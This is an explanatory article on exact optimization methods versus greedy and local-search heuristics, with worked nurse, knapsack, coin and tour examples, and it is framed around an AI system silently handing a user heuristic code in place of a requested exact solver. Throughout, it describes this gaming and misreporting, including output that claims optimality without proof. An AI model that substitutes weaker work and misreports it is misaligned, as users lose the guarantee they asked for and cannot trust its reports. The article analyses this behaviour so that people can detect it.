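# Greedy Heuristics Delivered in Place of Requested Exact Optimization Solvers

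## What a request for an exact solver asks for

Mathematical optimization means picking the best option from a set too large to go through by hand, such as the cheapest delivery routes, the most profitable production plan, or the staff roster that pleases the most people. Writing programs for this takes training. According to *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024), a paper on a language-model system that writes such programs, people still solve most of these problems by hand, with rules of thumb, because they lack that training. An AI system will now write the code for anyone who asks. Some users ask for an exact solver, which finds the best possible answer and proves that no other answer is better. An AI system may instead deliver code that applies a quick rule of thumb. The resulting answer is usable, but it may be worse than the best one, and the user can't tell by how much.

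In *Employee Scheduling*, a tutorial for Google's OR-Tools optimization software, a hospital supervisor must schedule four nurses over three days, with three shifts a day. There are 36 yes-or-no decisions, each about whether a particular nurse works a particular shift on a particular day. The schedule must obey three rules, called constraints: every shift has exactly one nurse, no nurse works more than one shift a day, and every nurse works at least two shifts. A schedule that satisfies every constraint is a feasible solution, and even this small problem has 5,184 of them. Nothing so far makes one better than another. A second version of the problem, with five nurses over a week, adds an objective, which is to grant as many of the nurses' 20 shift requests as possible. The number granted is the schedule's objective value. An optimal solution is a feasible solution whose objective value no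 other feasible solution beats.

A smaller case is easy to solve by hand. Three nurses cover one day, one shift each, and each nurse has rated the shifts from 0 to 10. The objective is to maximize the total rating of the assigned shifts.

| | Morning | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Only six schedules are feasible. The best puts Ana on the evening, Ben on the night and Chloe on the morning, for a total of 22.

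### How exact methods reach a guaranteed optimum

An exact method is an algorithm that, if run to completion, returns an optimal solution and proves that none is better. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, also call these "complete methods", because the search leaves nothing out. The search must rule out every alternative, but it can rule out thousands at once, without checking each one, by proving that none of them could be better than a solution it already has.

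Integer programming finds provably optimal solutions to problems whose variables must take whole values, such as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from the company behind a leading commercial solver, describes the standard algorithm, branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called the relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution the original problem does, so its optimum is a bound, a proved limit on how good any solution to the original can be. If the relaxed answer sets some variable to 5.7, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with the variable at 5 or less and the other with it at 6 or more, and repeats the procedure on each part. The best feasible solution found so far is called the incumbent. If the bound on a part is no better than the incumbent, the solver discards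 that part without searching it further. When no parts are left, the incumbent is optimal.

The nurse example shows the logic if we drop a different rule, the one against two nurses sharing a shift. Each nurse then gets their favorite shift, for a total of 9 + 7 + 8 = 24, so no valid schedule can exceed 24. But this assignment leaves the night shift empty, so the solver splits the problem into three cases, one for each shift Ana could work, and keeps the other two nurses off her shift. With Ana on the evening, the others' favorites among the remaining shifts bring the total to 22. This assignment happens to be a valid schedule, so it becomes the incumbent. The total cannot exceed 17 with Ana on the morning or 15 with Ana on the night. Neither case can beat 22, so the solver discards both and 22 is proved optimal.

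Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing each result for reuse. For the nurse schedule, it fills the shifts in order and records the best total that each group of nurses can reach on the shifts filled so far. The best totals for the morning and evening are 16 for Ana and Ben, 16 for Ana and Chloe, and 15 for Ben and Chloe. Adding the remaining nurse's rating for the night gives 17, 22 and 15. The method is exact because the rest of the day depends only on who is still free, not on how the others divided the earlier shifts, so it only needs to keep each group's best arrangement. For 20 nurses and 20 shifts, there are about a million groups, compared with more than two billion billion schedules. If a problem does not break up in this way, the method does not guarantee an optimal solution.

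Global optimization deals with quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or price, when the objective has several peaks or valleys. In a minimization problem, a method that only follows the slope stops in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. A global solver divides the range of the variables into regions and computes a bound on the objective in each. If it has already found a solution with an objective value of 3 and can prove that no solution in a region has a value below 4, it discards that region. It keeps dividing the remaining regions until the value of its best solution and the lowest remaining bound agree within a small tolerance. This is branch and bound again, applied to ranges of values. Gurobi's *Advanced Algorithms* (2022), a set of training slides, lists it as "spatial branching", the company's method for quadratic problems with several valleys.

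*Introduction and Concepts*, a chapter on solving general integer programs, notes that every known algorithm for them has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A user who asks for an exact method is therefore asking for a guarantee that may take hours to obtain, or may never be obtained.

### How greedy algorithms and local search work without a guarantee

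A heuristic looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. It can be a sensible choice because, as Da Ros and colleagues note, exhaustive search can take exponentially longer as problems grow, and many real applications need a good feasible solution in reasonable time but don't need proof that it is optimal.

A greedy algorithm builds a solution by making the choice that looks best at each step and never revising it. On the nurses' table, it first assigns Ana to the morning shift, for the highest rating, 9. The highest rating still available is Ben's 7 for the evening, which leaves Chloe with the night for 1 and brings the total to 17. The schedule is feasible because every shift has a nurse, but the first assignment was a mistake, even though it had the highest rating.

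Local search starts with a complete solution, improves it by small changes and stops when no small change helps. Suppose each change is a swap between two nurses, and the search starts from the greedy schedule. The three possible swaps give 15, 15 and 9, all worse than 17, so the search stops there. Reaching 22 would require moving all three nurses at once, which this search never tries. A worse starting schedule would have led to a better result. The schedule with Ana on the morning, Ben on the night and Chloe on the evening is worth only 15, but its best swap gives 22. More elaborate versions of local search use restarts or random moves to take advantage of this. They often find better answers, but they still cannot show that an answer is the best. A heuristic's possible shortfall from the optimum depends on the problem and the rule.

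A greedy routine in a program is only weak evidence that the program is not an exact solver, for two reasons. First, a greedy algorithm is exact for some problems, because its choices provably always lead to an optimum. For example, repeatedly adding the shortest link that does not close a loop connects a set of offices with the least total cable. Second, exact solvers use many heuristics themselves. Gurobi runs them during branch and bound because finding a good incumbent early lets it discard more of the search. A program is exact if a complete search, or a proof that makes one unnecessary, guarantees that its final answer is optimal.

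### What a solver returns besides the answer

A user who asks for integer programming will usually expect the code to call an existing solver, such as Gurobi or CP-SAT, the OR-Tools solver used in the nurse tutorial. Besides a schedule, these solvers return a status that reports what they have established. Krupke's *Parameters*, a chapter of an online guide to CP-SAT, lists five status values. OPTIMAL means that the solver found an optimal solution. FEASIBLE means that it found a solution that satisfies the constraints but did not prove it optimal, typically because time ran out. INFEASIBLE means that no solution exists. UNKNOWN means that the solver neither found a solution nor proved that none exists, and MODEL_INVALID means that the model specification is faulty.

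Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* has a longer list, which includes TIME_LIMIT for a run that hits its time limit and LOCALLY_OPTIMAL for a solution that passes only the local tests for an optimum. Even OPTIMAL means optimal within a tolerance, which is 0.01% by default for integer programs.

The other item is the bound, which together with the incumbent gives the optimality gap, the distance between the two, usually expressed as a percentage. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* reproduces the log of one run on a standard test problem in which lower is better. A heuristic found a first solution of 157,345 almost immediately, when the bound was 38,894, for a gap of 75.3%. Within the first second, the incumbent had dropped to 40,005 and the gap to 2.49%. The solver found no better solution after that. It continued for more than four seconds and over 300,000 subproblems, which only raised the bound until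 it met the incumbent and the gap reached zero.

That run shows that a user who requests an exact method gets a proof of optimality as well as a solution. Someone who wanted only a good solution could have stopped in the first second with the same answer. The rest of the run proved that no better solution existed, and without that proof nobody could have known that 40,005 was optimal and not 2% too high.

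The code around the solver determines whether any of this reaches the user. Google's *Class CpSolver*, the reference page for CP-SAT's Java interface, lists separate functions for the objective value and the bound, so a program can call one without the other. The nurse tutorial's Python version prints a schedule only if the status is OPTIMAL, while its Java version prints one if the status is either OPTIMAL or FEASIBLE, under the same heading, "Solution:".

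### When a substitution is silent

Silent substitution means delivering a different method from the one requested without saying so. For exact solvers, it takes three conditions together:

1. The user requested an exact method.
2. The delivered code does not perform one.
3. Nobody tells the user.

A request meets the first condition if the user names an exact method, such as integer programming, or asks for a proved optimum. "Make me a good roster" does not meet it. "Optimize the roster" is ambiguous because people use "optimize" loosely, so it is safer to treat it as leaving the method open.

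The second condition concerns what the code does when it runs. A function with "optimal" in its name may contain a greedy loop. Code that imports a solver library can also run only heuristics, since CP-SAT has a setting, described by Krupke, that switches off the complete search. Branch and bound with a time limit is still an exact method, and if it stops early, the status and gap show how far it got. A greedy routine meets the condition even if it finds the optimum on the user's data, because the user still has no proof that the answer is optimal.

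For the third condition, one plain sentence in the reply or the printed output counts as telling the user. A comment deep inside a long file is a borderline case, because the user may never open the file. Motive doesn't matter, because the user is in the same position whether the AI system misjudged what its own code does or its training has led it to pass off easy work as hard.

Several similar cases fail one of these tests. A user who asks for a fast heuristic and gets one has no grounds for complaint, however far the answer is from the optimum. An AI system is also not substituting silently if it explains that the problem looks too large for an exact method and that it has written a local search instead. That may be good advice, and the user can accept it or insist on the exact method and wait.

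Errors are harder to spot when an exact solver runs on an incorrect model. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues divide the work into two steps, formulating the problem mathematically and then solving it. The solver can work correctly even when the formulation is wrong. If the code for the three nurses omits the rule that each shift takes exactly one person, the solver will correctly report 24 as optimal for that model, with two nurses on the morning shift and nobody on the night shift. Krupke warns that a bound applies to the model as written, so it can give a false sense of quality when the model is inaccurate.

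Someone would at least notice the empty night shift. If the code instead contains a needless rule that Ana never works evenings, the solver returns 17 with the status OPTIMAL and produces the same schedule as the greedy algorithm. The two faults still need different repairs. Deleting one line fixes the model, while fixing the greedy program requires writing a complete search.

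## How far a greedy or local-search answer can fall short

The greedy nurse schedule scored 17 when 22 was possible, a loss of 23%, but that percentage doesn't predict the loss on other problems. A greedy algorithm always finds the optimum on some problems and can miss it by any factor on others, and small examples are enough to show both.

### Three worked examples

In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A company choosing projects within a budget faces the same problem. Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items.

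| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

The usual greedy rule packs items in order of value per unit of weight. It takes A, which leaves room for 4 more units, so neither B nor C fits and the total value is 9. Packing B and C instead fills the knapsack exactly and is worth 14, so the greedy answer loses 36% of the possible value.

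Local search does not help here if it can only add an item that fits or swap one packed item for one unpacked item. Starting from A, it has no room to add anything, and swapping A for B or C lowers the value to 7, so it stops at 9. To reach 14 from A, it would need a move that replaces one item with two. Starting from B alone, the same search could reach the optimum by adding C.

Dynamic programming can solve this example exactly in about 30 steps. Chekuri and Fox (2009), in *CS 598CSC*, lecture notes from a University of Illinois course on approximation algorithms, give its running time for the knapsack as proportional to the number of items times the capacity, so it can take far longer in cases where the capacity is an enormous number.

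The next example is to pay an amount of 6 with as few coins as possible, when the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. The greedy rule takes the largest coin that fits, so it pays 4 + 1 + 1, three coins. Two coins of 3 would do. Dynamic programming finds this by working up from smaller amounts. Let C(a) be the fewest coins that make up the amount a. The last coin paid must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, so

C(0) = 0, and C(a) = 1 + min{ C(a − 1), C(a − 3), C(a − 4) },

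leaving out any term in which the amount is negative. Filling in the values from left to right gives this table:

| Amount | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest coins, C(a) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coins the greedy rule uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For the amount 6, the recurrence compares C(5) = 2, C(3) = 1 and C(2) = 2. The smallest is C(3), so the answer is 1 + 1 = 2. The greedy rule takes the coin of 4 first, which leaves it with 1 + C(2) = 3. The difference here is only one coin, but it can be much larger. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, the greedy rule makes 200 from one 101 and ninety-nine 1s, using 100 coins instead of two.

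The last example is a continuous problem, finding the x that minimizes f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x. The curve has two valleys, with a low hill between them near x = 0.13. Gradient descent, the continuous counterpart of local search, repeatedly moves x downhill by an amount proportional to the slope, 4x³ − 8x + 1. At x = 1 the slope is −3, so the search moves right. If each step is a tenth of the slope, x goes to 1.3, then 1.36, then 1.34, and settles near 1.35, where f is about −2.62. The slope there is zero and every nearby point is higher, so the search stops. The bottom of the other valley, near x = −1.47, is at about −5.44, more than twice as deep.

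Restarting the search from several places easily fixes this case, because about half of the starting points between −2 and 2 lie on the better side of the hill. Restarting works less well with more variables. A sum of twenty such curves, each with its own variable, has just over a million (2²⁰) valleys. A random start leads to the deepest one about three times in a million. A program could minimize those twenty curves one at a time, but most real objectives can't be split up this way.

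### What mathematicians can guarantee

An approximation guarantee is a proven limit on how much worse than the optimum a heuristic's answer can be, whatever the data. *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Problems*, an early paper on the subject, found that some simple heuristics always come within a constant factor of the optimum, sometimes close to 1, while others have no fixed limit.

The greedy knapsack rule can fall short of the optimum by any factor. Chekuri and Fox show this with two items and a knapsack of capacity W. One item has weight 1 and value 2, and the other has weight W and value W. The greedy rule packs the light item first because it has more value per unit of weight, and then the heavy one no longer fits. If W is 1,000, the greedy answer is worth 2 and the optimum is worth 1,000. The ratio gets worse without limit as W grows.

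Packing the most valuable items first can also fall far short of the best answer. In a knapsack example from MIT OpenCourseWare, the capacity is 100 and items can be packed more than once. One item has weight 100 and value 100, and another has weight 1 and value 99. The rule packs the heavy item for a total value of 100, while a hundred copies of the light one would be worth 9,900.

One extra line of code repairs the ratio rule by comparing the greedy packing with the most valuable single item and returning whichever is worth more. Chekuri and Fox prove that the result is always worth at least half the optimum. Their proof starts with the first item that the greedy rule leaves out. If the program could cut that item and pack just enough of it to fill the knapsack, no packing could be worth more, because every unit of capacity would hold the most valuable material available. The packed items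 and the whole left-out item are therefore together worth at least as much as the optimum, so one of the two must be worth at least half of it. In the example with A, B and C, the packed items are worth 9 and the left-out item is worth 7. The repaired rule still returns 9, which is 64% of the optimum and above the guaranteed half.

The loss also shrinks when the items are small relative to the capacity. Chekuri and Fox show that if no item takes up more than 1% of the capacity, the plain greedy rule achieves at least 99% of the optimal value. A greedy routine is therefore much riskier for choosing among a dozen large projects than for loading thousands of small parcels onto a ship.

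**Set cover.** Suppose a railway must staff a list of trips, and each possible crew duty covers some of them at a certain cost. Finding the cheapest set of duties that covers every trip is a set-cover problem. The greedy rule repeatedly picks the duty with the lowest cost per newly covered trip. Chvátal (1979), in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, proved that the greedy cost is at most H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the optimum, where d is the number of trips in the largest duty. This limit grows logarithmically and is approximately 0.58 + ln d (algnotes, *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*). If the largest duty covers 10 trips, the greedy cost is at most about 2.9 times the optimum, and if it covers 100, at most about 5.2 times.

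The proof splits the cost of each duty the greedy rule picks equally among the trips that duty newly covers. Take any duty in the optimal solution, with cost c and k trips. When the greedy rule covers the first of those trips, this duty is still available at c/k per trip, so that trip's share is at most c/k. When the rule covers the next one, the duty still has at least k − 1 uncovered trips, so the share is at most c/(k − 1), and so on up to c for the last. The k shares add up to at most c × H(k). Adding this up over all the duties in the optimal solution gives Chvátal's limit.

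Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give a case where the greedy rule can use six sets to cover 32 elements, although two sets of 16 would cover them all. A third set also has 16 elements, half from each of those two. If the greedy rule picks it first, the two good sets have only eight uncovered elements each, and a fourth set also covers eight. The same tie recurs at four and then two elements, and the greedy rule can pick the wrong set each time. Each doubling of the number of elements adds one set to the greedy answer, while the optimum stays at two.

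No other fast method can offer a much better guarantee for set cover. According to algnotes, a logarithmic limit is the best any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Exact methods avoid this limit because they may take exponentially long.

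**Delivery tours.** The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. The nearest-neighbor rule always goes next to the closest place not yet visited. *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 1977) proves that for n places, the rule's tour is at most ½⌈log₂ n⌉ + ½ times as long as the shortest one, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 places, the limit is 5.5 times the shortest length. The proof assumes that going directly from one place to another is never longer than going through a third (the triangle inequality).

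The nearest-neighbor rule can do this badly, apart from a constant factor, even on a plain grid. In *On the Nearest Neighbor Rule for the Metric Traveling Salesman Problem*, Hougardy and Wilde (2014) place cities on two long parallel rows. They build each grid from two copies of a smaller one with a strip of six cities between them. The rule can finish the left copy in its middle, jump to the strip, visit only some of the cities there, work through the right copy and then jump back for the rest. Each doubling of the grid adds jumps with a total length of about a quarter of the optimal tour. With 16,378 cities, the shortest tour has length 16,378 and the nearest-neighbor tour is more than three times as long. This result depends on unlucky tie-breaking, but moving the cities very slightly removes the ties and forces the bad tour.

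Without the triangle inequality, there is no useful guarantee. Air fares can violate it, since a direct flight can cost more than two connecting ones. Suppose A–B and B–C cost 1 each, A–C and B–D cost 2 each, and flying between D and either A or C costs 100. Starting from A, the nearest-neighbor rule produces the route A–B–C–D–A, which costs 1 + 1 + 100 + 100 = 202. This is the most expensive round trip, as the only other two cost 105 each. *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* (Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich) proved that such cases exist for any number of cities, both for nearest neighbor and for a greedy rule that adds the cheapest links first.

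Local search has weak guarantees too. Its best-known version for tours, 2-Opt, removes two links, reconnects the tour the other way and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. Johnson and McGeoch (1997) report in their survey of heuristics, *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, that from an unlucky starting tour, 2-Opt can stop at a tour at least ¼√n times as long as the optimum, or 25 times as long for 10,000 cities, even when the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Allowing bigger changes does not remove the problem, since Rosenkrantz and colleagues constructed tours almost twice as long as the optimum that cannot be improved by changing up to a quarter of their links.

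### How heuristics perform on standard test problems

Mathematicians constructed these bad cases deliberately. Johnson and McGeoch tested the same heuristics on more ordinary data. Since nobody knew the shortest tour for the largest problems, they compared each tour with the Held–Karp bound, which comes from a relaxation and is typically about 0.7% below the optimum for random points in the plane. The table gives the average excess over that bound for 1,000 cities.

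| Method | Random points in the plane | Random distances |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 26% | 240% |
| Greedy, shortest links first | 17% | 170% |
| 2-Opt | 4.9% | 70% |
| 3-Opt (changes up to three links) | 3.1% | 33% |

For points in the plane, these figures hardly depend on the number of cities. The nearest-neighbor excess is 25.6% for 100 cities and 23.3% for a million. It is also about 26% on 15 large problems from TSPLIB, a public collection that includes circuit boards and real geography. When each distance is an independent random number, the triangle inequality usually fails and every method gets worse as the problem grows. The nearest-neighbor excess then reaches 410% at about 32,000 cities. Johnson and McGeoch see no practical use for random distances of this kind, but the results show how much a heuristic's reputation depends on the data used to test it.

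A heuristic with a better guarantee can give worse answers in practice. Rosenkrantz and colleagues proved that a rule called nearest insertion never produces a tour more than twice the optimal length, a far better guarantee than nearest neighbor has. Johnson and McGeoch leave nearest insertion out of their detailed comparison because simpler rules with worse guarantees produce better tours.

A better starting tour does not always lead to a better final tour. In Johnson and McGeoch's tests on 1,000 random points, 2-Opt improved greedy starting tours from 17.6% above the bound to 4.9%. It improved tours from the Clarke-Wright rule, which builds a tour by merging separate trips from a hub, only from 11.4% to 8.5%. Johnson and McGeoch suggest that a starting tour needs some flaws for local search to work on.

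Set cover has a similar gap between theory and practice, though the losses are larger than those of a good tour heuristic. In *A Surprisal-Based Greedy Heuristic for the Set Covering Problem*, Adamo, Ghiani and colleagues (2023) ran Chvátal's greedy rule on standard test problems and compared its costs with the best known solutions. The greedy costs were on average 12.65% higher on 25 small problems and 13.78% higher on 45 others. On seven large problems from real railway crew scheduling, they were on average 22.84% higher, with individual results ranging from 12% to 29%. The best known solution is not always optimal, so the true losses may be somewhat higher.

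Five of the test problems have 1,000 elements and sets that average 50 elements. Chvátal's upper bound on the greedy cost for these problems is at least 4.5 times the optimum, but the greedy answers cost only about 16% more than the best known solutions. Adamo and colleagues also tried their own greedy rule, which favors sets whose elements few other sets cover. It cut the average excess on the railway problems to 15.64%, which is still large for a railway's crew budget.

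These averages may not carry over to other problems. Johnson and McGeoch warn that the traveling salesman problem may be unusual, because methods that build a solution step by step do surprisingly well on it and poorly on many others. Each guarantee also applies only to one particular rule. The greedy knapsack rule alone guarantees no fixed fraction of the optimum, but comparing its answer with the best single item and keeping the better of the two guarantees at least half. A routine that an AI system makes up for a user's problem may have no proven guarantee.

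An exact method would often have been practical at these sizes. Johnson and McGeoch wrote in the 1990s that workstations routinely solved problems of 100 cities or fewer to optimality within a few minutes. The handbook chapter *Local Search and Metaheuristics* reports that Concorde, a specialized exact program, later solved every problem with up to 3,200 cities in a standard collection, all but one of them with its default settings. For a hundred delivery stops scattered at random, a nearest-neighbor routine adds about 25% to the distance and saves a few minutes of computing on a 1990s machine.

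### When a greedy algorithm is exact

A user who gets a greedy program loses nothing if it is exact for their problem. According to slides from UC Davis, a proof of exactness usually relies on two properties: the greedy choice is part of some optimal solution, and what remains after that choice is a smaller problem of the same kind.

A greedy rule can find an optimal schedule for a single meeting room. Each request has a fixed start and end time, and the aim is to accept as many requests as possible. The rule accepts the request that ends first, discards every request that overlaps it, and repeats. This is optimal because, in any optimal schedule, the earliest meeting can be replaced with the one that ends first of all. The new meeting ends no later than the old one, so it can't clash with the rest, and the number of meetings stays the same. The same argument then applies to the remaining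 requests.

Whether a greedy schedule is optimal depends on both the rule and the objective. A rule that accepts the shortest meeting first can take one from 11:45 to 12:15 and block two longer ones, from 9 to 12 and from 12 to 3. Accepting the earliest-finishing meeting first maximizes the number of meetings, but it can fail if the requests pay different amounts. It would accept a $50 booking from 9 to 10 and turn down a $1,000 booking for the whole day.

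Greedy choices are safe in a more general structure called a matroid, which is a family of feasible sets with two properties. First, removing elements from a feasible set always leaves a feasible set. Second, if one feasible set has more elements than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking a constraint. A classical theorem states that when the first property holds, picking elements in order of value is optimal for every assignment of values if and only if the second property also holds.

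The knapsack example lacks the second property. The set {B, C} is larger than {A}, but neither B nor C fits alongside A, so the greedy rule got stuck after choosing A. The office network from the previous section has the property. If one loop-free set of cables has more links than another, at least one of its links joins two groups of offices that the smaller set leaves unconnected, so adding that link to the smaller set cannot close a loop. This is why Kruskal's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the shortest link that doesn't close a loop, gives the cheapest network.

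Greedy payment is also optimal for some coin systems. With US coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, an optimal payment never contains five pennies, two nickels, three dimes, or two dimes and a nickel, because fewer coins could replace any of these. The coins smaller than a quarter therefore add up to at most 24 cents, so the payment must use as many quarters as fit. The same reasoning applies to dimes and then to nickels, so the optimal payment is the greedy one. Without the nickel, greedy payment can use too many coins. It pays 30 cents with a quarter and five pennies instead of three dimes. Greedy payment is also optimal in any system that includes a coin of value 1 and in which each larger coin is a multiple of the next smaller one.

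Even the knapsack problem has easy versions. Chekuri and Fox note that packing the smallest items first is optimal if all items are worth the same. The value-per-weight rule is also optimal if the program can pack fractions of items, as with grain or fuel.

*Lecture 14* from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology notes that when greedy algorithms are optimal, they are usually the simplest and most efficient available. Someone who asks for integer programming to plan a cable network and gets Kruskal's algorithm instead has a faster program that is still guaranteed to find an optimal answer, though the reply would still be better if it mentioned the change.

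A proof that the greedy rule is exact, however, covers only the problem as stated. If the supplier sells cables only in bundles, each with its own price, the task becomes choosing the cheapest set of bundles that connects all the offices. Here, algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization* gives the greedy rule only an approximation guarantee, which depends on the size of the largest bundle. A program that was exact for single cables can return a network that costs more than necessary.

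## Why the shortfall does not show in the output

The greedy packing from the previous section weighs 6, within the limit of 10, and is worth 9. Anyone can confirm both numbers in seconds, but doing so doesn't show that another packing is worth 14. The same is true of the greedy nurse schedule, where every shift has a nurse and the ratings add up to 17. Everything in the output is correct, so a user who checks it line by line will find no error.

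### Why optimality is harder to check than feasibility

A claim that 14 is the best possible value has two parts: some packing is worth 14, and no packing is worth more. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), a paper on finding the smallest possible logic circuits, points out that people can't check both parts in the same way. The packing itself proves that 14 is possible, but there is no similar object to show that 15 is impossible, so users usually have to trust the program on that part.

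Pandey's main example is a circuit used in AES, a standard encryption method. Re-running a 108-gate version to confirm that it computes the right function took 17.5 microseconds. Since 2001, researchers have published nine gate counts for this circuit, bringing the best down from 108 to 88, the latest with help from OpenAI's models. But the only lower limit available is 32 gates, which comes from a simple counting argument, so nobody knows yet whether 88 is close to the optimum.

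Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for this difference. If the answer to "Is there a packing worth at least 15?" is yes, the packing itself is short evidence that proves it. Questions whose yes answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time form the class NP. The opposite question, "Is every packing worth less than 15?", belongs to co-NP, the class of questions whose no answers have such evidence. A single packing worth 15 would prove that the answer is no, but a yes is a claim about every packing. If yes answers to all co-NP questions also had such evidence, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most researchers believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

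Checking optimality is in general as hard as finding the optimum. Suppose a fast program could tell whether a given packing is optimal, and the knapsack example had a fourth item that weighs 10 and so fills the knapsack alone. If this item is worth 13, packing it alone is not optimal, because B and C together are worth 14. If it is worth 14, packing it alone is optimal. From these two answers, we can conclude that the best value of the original items is 14. Halving the range of possible values with each question would find the best value among a million in about 20 questions. A fast checker would therefore give a fast way to compute the optimum, which nobody has for hard problems such as set cover.

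Short proofs of optimality exist when the variables don't have to be whole numbers. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, give the example of minimizing 2x + y when 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1. The solution x = 3/7, y = 1/7 has a value of exactly 1, so it is optimal. Every linear program that has an optimum has a similar proof. Cheung and colleagues warn that an integer program may not have a proof of reasonable size.

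### How a bound reveals the shortfall

Some individual integer programs, including the knapsack example, still have short proofs. If fractions of items are allowed, the best choice is all of A and then four fifths of B in the remaining 4 units of capacity, for a value of 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6. This is a relaxation, so no ordinary packing can be worth more than 14.6, and because all the values are whole numbers, none can be worth more than 14. B and C together are worth 14, so they are optimal.

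Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* defines the optimality gap as

gap = |incumbent − bound| / |incumbent|.

For the greedy answer, this is (14.6 − 9)/9, or 62%. Other solvers and papers divide by other quantities, and the result also depends on whether the program rounds the bound down first:

| Bound | Gap as a share of the incumbent, 9 | Gap as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 62% | 38% |
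| 14 | 56% | 36% |

All four percentages describe the same packing, but only the 36% equals the true loss, because the rounded bound happens to be the optimum. Gurobi's *MIPGap*, an older page of the same manual, divides the gap by the upper bound, which would give 38% here. Johnson and McGeoch's results for delivery tours also divide the excess by the bound. The choice of denominator can change the figure greatly. In the solver log from the first section, the initial solution had a gap of 75.3% by Gurobi's formula but was 305% above the bound.

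Gurobi notes that the gap can even grow as the solution improves if the incumbent and the bound have opposite signs. Suppose a company minimizes its net cost, the bound is −10 and the incumbent is 20. The gap is 30/20, or 150%. A better solution with a cost of 5 has a gap of 15/5, or 300%.

A greedy routine has no gap to report because it never computes a bound. The knapsack is one of the few problems where this is easy to fix. The routine has already sorted the items by value per unit of weight, so one more line could add the value of the fraction of the next item that fits and print the upper bound of 14.6 beside the 9. A proven guarantee also implies a bound, though often a loose one. If the greedy rule for set cover returns a cost of 100 and no set covers more than 10 elements, Chvátal's limit of about 2.9 times the optimum implies that the optimum is at least 34. The possible saving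 is therefore anywhere from zero to 66%.

### What a solver status establishes

CP-SAT's OPTIMAL status usually means that no better solution exists, but CP-SAT also returns it when the problem has no objective or when the search stops at a gap limit. The example in Google's *CP-SAT Solver* asks for three numbers from 0 to 2, with the first two different. It has 18 solutions and no objective, so CP-SAT returns OPTIMAL for the first solution it finds. If a nurse-scheduling program includes all the constraints but leaves out the nurses' preferences, and so has no objective, it will report OPTIMAL for any valid roster. OR-Tools' *Interface SatParametersOrBuilder* lists a setting that stops the search once the optimality gap is small enough, and CP-SAT returns OPTIMAL in that case too.

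On a plan that costs $10 million, Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.01% leaves room for a saving of up to $1,000. Gurobi's support article *What is the MIPGap* justifies this default by saying that computers have limited numerical precision and that closing the last fraction of the gap takes far more work than it is worth. But the programmer can raise the tolerance to any value, and the status will still be OPTIMAL. With a tolerance of 70%, Gurobi could stop at the greedy knapsack answer, whose gap is 62%, and report it as optimal. Energy Exemplar's software for modeling energy markets has a similar setting, and its documentation warns that the gap "is not a measure of optimality".

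Local optimizers for continuous problems also report success, but this does not mean they found the global minimum. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns a flag called "success", which its documentation defines as whether the optimizer exited successfully. Scientific Python's tutorial *Mathematical optimization* shows a typical result, with "success: True" and the message "Optimization terminated successfully." That run did find the global minimum. But on the curve with two valleys from the previous section, a local optimizer would report success at −2.62 just as it would at −5.44.

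SciPy's flag is enough to indicate a global minimum if the objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function cannot have a second, shallower valley, so any local minimum is also a global one, as Scientific Python notes. Any constraints must also leave a region without holes or dents. The flag does not show whether these conditions hold. Some systems have more informative labels. GAMS, a language for writing optimization models, has separate codes for an optimal solution, a locally optimal one and a feasible one from a run that stopped early.

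A greedy routine written from scratch has no solver status. It can still print "Optimal solution found", because a programmer can put any text in a print statement. The user has to find the code that produced the message to learn whether it reports a real solver status.

### Why ordinary tests miss the error

The most natural test of an optimization program checks that its answers satisfy the constraints. A greedy program for paying with coins of 1, 3 and 4 passes this test for every amount, since its coins always add up to the amount. To show that the program is not optimal, a test must compare the number of coins with the true minimum for an amount where the greedy rule fails.

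Up to 100, the rule fails only at 6 and every fourth amount after that, 24 amounts in all. At 10, for example, it pays 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 4 + 3 + 3. A programmer who works out the right answers by hand for the amounts 1 to 5 will find no error. A test of five amounts chosen at random between 1 and 100 would also miss the error about a quarter of the time. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, the greedy rule first fails at 200.

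People often test on small problems because they can work out the answers by hand, but an early mistake is also less likely to do harm in a small problem. In a delivery problem with three places, the nearest-neighbor rule always finds the shortest route because there is only one possible round trip.

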